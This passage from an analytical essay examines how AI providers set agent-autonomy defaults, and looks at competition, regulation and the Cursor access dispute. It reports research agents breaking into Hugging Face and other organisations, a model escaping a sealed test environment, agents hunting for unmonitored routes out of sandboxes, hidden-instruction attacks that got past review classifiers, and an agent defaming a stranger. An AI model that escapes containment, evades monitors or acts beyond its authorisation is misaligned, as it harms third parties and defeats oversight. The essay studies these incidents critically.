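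Until better data exist, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. If leakage is between 1% and 10%, and the people outside are between one and ten times as reckless as the average, the million-user example leaves between 0.1 and 10 harmful grants a year. The chance of at least one is then between 9.5% and almost 100%. If we learned that the people outside are no more reckless than average, the top of that range would fall to 63%, even if their exact number remained unknown.

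## How to judge the firms that now decide

The last calculations used an assumed 5% chance that each firm would wrongly permit something harmful. The real chance presumably varies between firms and kinds of harm. An assessor can still learn a good deal about a firm's judgement from how fast it corrects mistakes, what it gains by loosening its limits, how it runs its own agents and who can overrule it.

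### When a default is wrong

When a provider sets a bad default, the mistake affects everyone who keeps that default, and so does the correction. Suppose a bad default harms one outsider a day for every 10,000 people who use it. A provider with a million users then causes 100 harms a day, or 300 in all if it takes three days to notice and fix the problem. If the users choose for themselves instead and 2% of them pick the bad setting, they cause only two harms a day. But each of them has to discover the mistake separately, and if that takes 150 days on average, the total is also 300.

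The provider causes less harm than its users once you count how often it errs. If 2% of users get each such setting wrong, they cause 300 harms per setting. If the provider also gets 2% of its defaults wrong, it causes 300 harms for one default in 50 and none for the others, an average of six. This average is lower only because the provider corrects its mistakes in three days instead of 150. A provider that took 150 days would do as much harm on average as its users, but all of it would come from one default in 50.

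Three days is plausible when a fault annoys a million customers, because many of them will complain. It is much less plausible when the fault harms strangers who don't know which company's model was involved. Even a quick correction can't undo permanent harm done on the first day.

Corrections can also introduce new mistakes. After Apollo Research's attacks on the Claude Code classifier, Anthropic strengthened it by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If a classifier starts out missing 120 attacks in 1,000, a change like this stops about 60 of them and lets through about 18 others. That is a clear improvement, but the 18 attacks that the old version would have caught now work against every user with a similar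 setup.

Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many deciders rely on the same model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can lead to worse decisions overall even when the shared model is more accurate than each decider's own method. In the paper's example, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. If both use the same ranking, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistakes instead of taking a fresh look at the applicants the first firm passed over.

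Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found in *Picking on the Same Person?* that systems that share training data tend to fail the same individuals. For Lena, the security researcher, this could matter more than any single provider's error rate. Suppose three providers each wrongly refuse 5% of honest applicants. All three will refuse the same applicant only once in 8,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in 20 if they all err about the same people.

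When providers make similar errors, it is less likely that at least one of them permits something harmful, but more likely that a user wrongly refused by one will be refused by the others. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so wrongly refused users could have fewer alternatives as providers' classifiers improve.

### What competition does to limits

The unilateralist's curse also applies to firms. If five firms each have a 5% chance of erring, independently of one another, there is a 22.6% chance that at least one errs.

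The least cautious firm determines which permissions are available, though most people may never use them. Suppose five firms have equal shares of the market, one of them lets agents publish software without approval, and 5% of the other firms' customers switch to it for this permission. Then 24% of users have the permission. If the other four firms loosen their limits to keep those customers, everyone has it. An assessor should therefore worry most about whether rivals copy the least cautious firm when harms come one victim at a time. But the first firm to loosen its limits may be enough to allow a release that nobody can take back.

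Rivals don't always copy each other's defaults. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced automatic review a month apart, but by September only Anthropic had made it the default. A shared commercial incentive didn't lead them to the same setting, at least within those months.

The incentive is still strong. Anthropic reports a 25% difference in code changes but doesn't explain how it made the comparison. If auto mode accounts for all of that difference, a team that went back to manual approval would lose a fifth of its output. No provider would want to ask that of its customers while its rivals didn't. So even if later evidence weighed against automatic review, Anthropic might find the decision hard to reverse.

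When Anthropic changed the default, it stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's computing, which removes one reason for users to turn the review off. But Anthropic now pays for every check and would save money by checking less, so an assessor should ask what share of actions the classifier reviews and track it over time.

Competition can also push firms to tighten their limits. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run its hidden-instruction attacks against OpenAI's Codex as well, and 5.83% of them succeeded under OpenAI's automatic review, compared with none under Anthropic's. (OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published this.) Advertising such a result makes sense only if customers care about it, and they have good reason to, because the attacks would have stolen their data or money. But Scott Shambaugh, whom an agent defamed on its blog, wasn't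 a customer of any provider involved, and no customer had much reason to pay for his protection. Competition on safety is therefore weakest for the harms the unilateralist's curse is about.

OpenAI's treatment of its Astra models is the best evidence that a firm will hold back a model even when doing so costs money. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and how it reported its work to the user. Both traits determine how safely a person can leave an agent alone. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, almost two months later, while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and its main rival was days away from going public.

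This restraint may also have been good business, since customers don't want an agent that ignores their instructions and OpenAI was under scrutiny after several security incidents. A harder test is whether a firm will impose a limit that protects only strangers and annoys paying customers. OpenAI came close to passing it with GPT-6.2 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the model's price but tightened its cybersecurity safeguards, which it expected to hinder some legitimate security work.

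### What the firms' own agents did

Permission modes, usage policies and access tiers apply to customers but not to a provider's own experiments, where the most serious known incidents began.

OpenAI ran the test that led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face without the models' usual safeguards because it expected the isolated test environment to contain the models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Only four days later did OpenAI conclude that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test were involved.

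OpenAI then began searching roughly 50 petabytes of records for other cases. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*. This figure isn't a count of break-ins. OpenAI says that in some cases its models used the internet in unintended ways, or had weaker restrictions than it would now choose. The agents that gained access to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, were also OpenAI's. The company still considers the Hugging Face attack the most severe case it has found.

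In September, a research model got onto the internet from what should have been a sealed environment and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company started again on 1 October. It now trains these models with no internet access. This was its second pause in two months, after a two-week suspension of one kind of training in August.

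OpenAI also had agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few services it had kept connected for purposes such as logging. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that an agent could easily use while hiding from its monitors. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, then reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

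Anthropic has also disclosed that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April, but Anthropic did not disclose the breaches until 30 July.

In the providers' defence, somebody has to find out what a new model can do before customers get it, and a test with every safeguard on may not reveal that. OpenAI also paused its work, notified the organisations affected and let outsiders publish what they found, which suggests it was not trying to hide its mistakes.

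But the Hugging Face test is an example of overrating a risky action. OpenAI's staff had far more expertise than Paul and good reason to be careful, and they still misjudged whether the environment would contain the model. An assessor should therefore be slow to assume that a provider's experts have a negligible error rate. Their mistakes also involve the strongest models and, in tests like this one, the weakest safeguards.

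Checking whether a company follows the rules it sets for others can help in judging it, provided you also check which activities those rules cover. Anthropic uses auto mode by default for all its internal work in Claude Code, and OpenAI applies its managed requirements to its own employees. Both practices cover staff using a finished product. The incidents came from research models in training or under test, so a provider's rules for those models need a separate assessment.

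### Who can overrule a provider

If Paul's employer dislikes one of Claude Code's defaults, its administrator can change the default for the company. Someone outside the company who is harmed by the default has fewer options.

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and test a model, either itself or through independent experts. It can also order a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

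These powers are better suited to dealing with a dangerous model than with a careless default setting. The Act's strictest duties for model providers concern systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public safety. A change in who reviews an agent's shell commands may not count as a systemic risk, even if it leaves many small projects worse protected. A provider can also change a default in an afternoon, much faster than a regulator can investigate the change.

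Illinois has an audit law. An audit can establish whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. Following the procedures doesn't mean they are strict enough, and an auditor who finds a problem still needs somebody with the power to act on it. How much credit a company deserves for an audit depends partly on who chose the auditor and whether the audit covered internal tests as well as products.

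Other commitments depend on the companies' goodwill. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it.

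Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. METR and Redwood's discoveries at OpenAI suggest that such access is worth having. But evaluators who can't stop a test or a release can only report what they see, and either company can withdraw its pledge.

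One argument against giving outsiders much more power than this is that a government that could rewrite providers' defaults would become a central decider too, with its own errors and interests, and fewer people who understand the products. Providers can also respond to a new attack within days, which is a good reason to leave the details of a classifier to the company, but a weaker reason to let the company decide alone whether it has hurt anyone, because it has an interest in the answer.

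All these arrangements also deal mainly with providers that permit too much. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but none of these measures gives Lena an obvious way to make OpenAI reconsider if it wrongly refuses her application. A provider that fears regulators more than it fears disappointed applicants has a reason to refuse in doubtful cases. An assessor should check separately who can challenge a limit for being too strict.

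### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

A provider's power to refuse access can also affect a competitor. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the programming tool Cursor. SpaceX also owns xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes with OpenAI. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed cutoff of 12 November, and would give it no new models before then.

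OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Twitter had done so after he bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, he admitted that xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's output. OpenAI also said that the coming release of Astra made it more accountable for how customers used its models. Its contract allowed it to cancel only within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

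Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, and an Anthropic co-founder said his company would keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. The cutoff would therefore have done limited damage to Cursor, but much more to a tool that relied on OpenAI for most of its traffic.

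OpenAI had specific grievances, one of them based on sworn testimony, but none concerned how carefully Cursor's users supervised their agents. A programmer who read every command would have lost OpenAI's models along with one who had turned off all the approval prompts. Both could have kept using the models in Cursor with their own OpenAI keys, and Cursor's software would still have decided when to ask for approval. The plan would have changed which account the requests came through while leaving the agents as free as before. OpenAI might even have learned more about who was using its models, since each programmer would have needed an account.

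The cutoff never took effect. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement includes stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their output, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

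If those protections solved the problem OpenAI described in August, the threat to end access achieved something useful. But OpenAI hasn't said what the protections are or why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wants more revenue before it sells shares to the public and that SpaceX would like it as a data-centre customer. Without the terms, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed its mind for safety or commercial reasons.

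Anthropic has used the same power. According to *Access Revoked*, an article in the AI Central newsletter, Anthropic restricted the programming tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal comparisons before launching a model.

One test of a refusal like these is whether the provider has treated a non-rival customer the same way for the same conduct. It also matters whether the provider would restore access once the customer fixed the problem, and whether anyone other than the provider decides when it is fixed. In Cursor's case, the two companies settled the matter between themselves.

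### The case for letting people act alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites the record of successful mavericks, and it also argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, because they want to fit in and stay loyal to their friends, and dissenters risk punishment. Finding a better way of doing something is also difficult. A general rule in favour of conformity would add to these obstacles. Where an action is dangerous, as with sharing weapons technology, the essay says that people mostly understand the harm already and that well-meaning individuals cause little of it. Anyone who wants to stop an action should therefore point to the specific harm.

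The essay's examples, which include Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, support different conclusions about AI agents. Petrov was a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and declined to report an attack, which may have prevented a disaster. A person who rejects a bad command at an approval prompt also stops an error from being passed on, so Petrov's case is an argument for keeping people in the process.

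Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis, and Tubman helped people escape slavery. Both defied authorities that had no concern for the common good. As a commenter on the essay points out, the curse gives no reason to defer to people who aren't trying to do what is best for all. The same reasoning weakens the case for deferring to a provider whenever its profits conflict with other people's safety.

Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which a hospital could try on one ward and abandon if it failed. Much of the record of successful mavericks consists of similarly reversible actions. Other commenters reply that technology's effects are increasingly global and hard to undo, so the past may be a poor guide. One commenter answers that people in every age could have claimed the same. This disagreement is hard to settle in general, but an assessor can usually tell whether a particular action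 is reversible.

The best reply in defense of central limits is that people like Tubman knew what they were doing and had thought hard about it. Paul has decided not to look at the commands his agent runs, so he isn't acting on an unpopular opinion about each one. If a provider requires his approval before the agent publishes a release, he can still publish one that every other maintainer dislikes. He loses the freedom to publish it unread, and the historical record offers little support for that freedom.

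Even the Claude Code classifier, which bans an agent in auto mode from sending secrets to outsiders, doesn't stop a person from leaking them. A modern Daniel Ellsberg could leave auto mode or send the documents himself.

This reply doesn't work for limits on what a model will help with or who may use it. If Lena has found a danger that nobody else takes seriously, and every provider refuses to help her prove it, the providers have obstructed the kind of person the essay defends. Providers should therefore have to meet a higher standard to justify those limits than to justify an approval step, and name the specific harm they expect to prevent.

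### Resilience instead of restricted access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to restricted access for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should favor resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) over policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands.

They doubt that restrictions can last, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think restrictions make society more fragile. If only a few companies may supply powerful models, many systems depend on the same ones, and a flaw in one model can affect all the systems that use it at once. If a restriction then fails, people who never prepared for that are left exposed.

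Narayanan and Kapoor also argue for strengthening defences downstream of the model. A model that writes a persuasive e-mail often lacks the context to distinguish a marketing campaign from a fraud, but the e-mail service that delivers it can check the sender and the links. Other measures they favour include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and competition between models, including open-weight ones.

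After the Hugging Face attack, for example, several American banks began preparing for their own agents to fail, according to Business Standard. They are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had started. They are also testing backup procedures for loan processing and fraud detection, so that they can shut an agent down without stopping the work. One source said the attack had shown that written instructions may not be enough to control an agent. These defences don't depend on which model the bank uses or whether its provider has chosen a good default.

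The argument for central limits is strongest where no downstream defence exists yet. In the earlier hospital example, fixing the software everywhere took ten months, and the limit gave defenders some of that time. Banks have money, security staff and a legal duty to protect their customers. Shambaugh had none of these when an agent published its post about him, and he could do little but respond. If providers wait until every possible victim is resilient, those slowest to prepare bear the harm.

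The two approaches also work better together than the debate suggests. Take the earlier example of a million users who would make ten harmful grants of autonomy a year. A provider limit that covers all but a reckless 1% of them reduces the average to one a year, with a 63% chance of at least one harmful release. Suppose instead that the service distributing the software asks a person to confirm each release, and that this stops 80% of the harmful ones whatever model the agent runs on. An average of two a year would still get through, with an 86% chance of at least one. With both measures, the average falls to 0.2 and the chance to 18%.

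The confirmation step adds so much because it also covers people the provider can't reach. It would catch some bad releases from an agent running on a private copy of an open-weight model, or on an account that a reseller obtained by fraud. But it protects only people who get their software through that service, so it wouldn't stop an agent from publishing defamatory posts on its own website.
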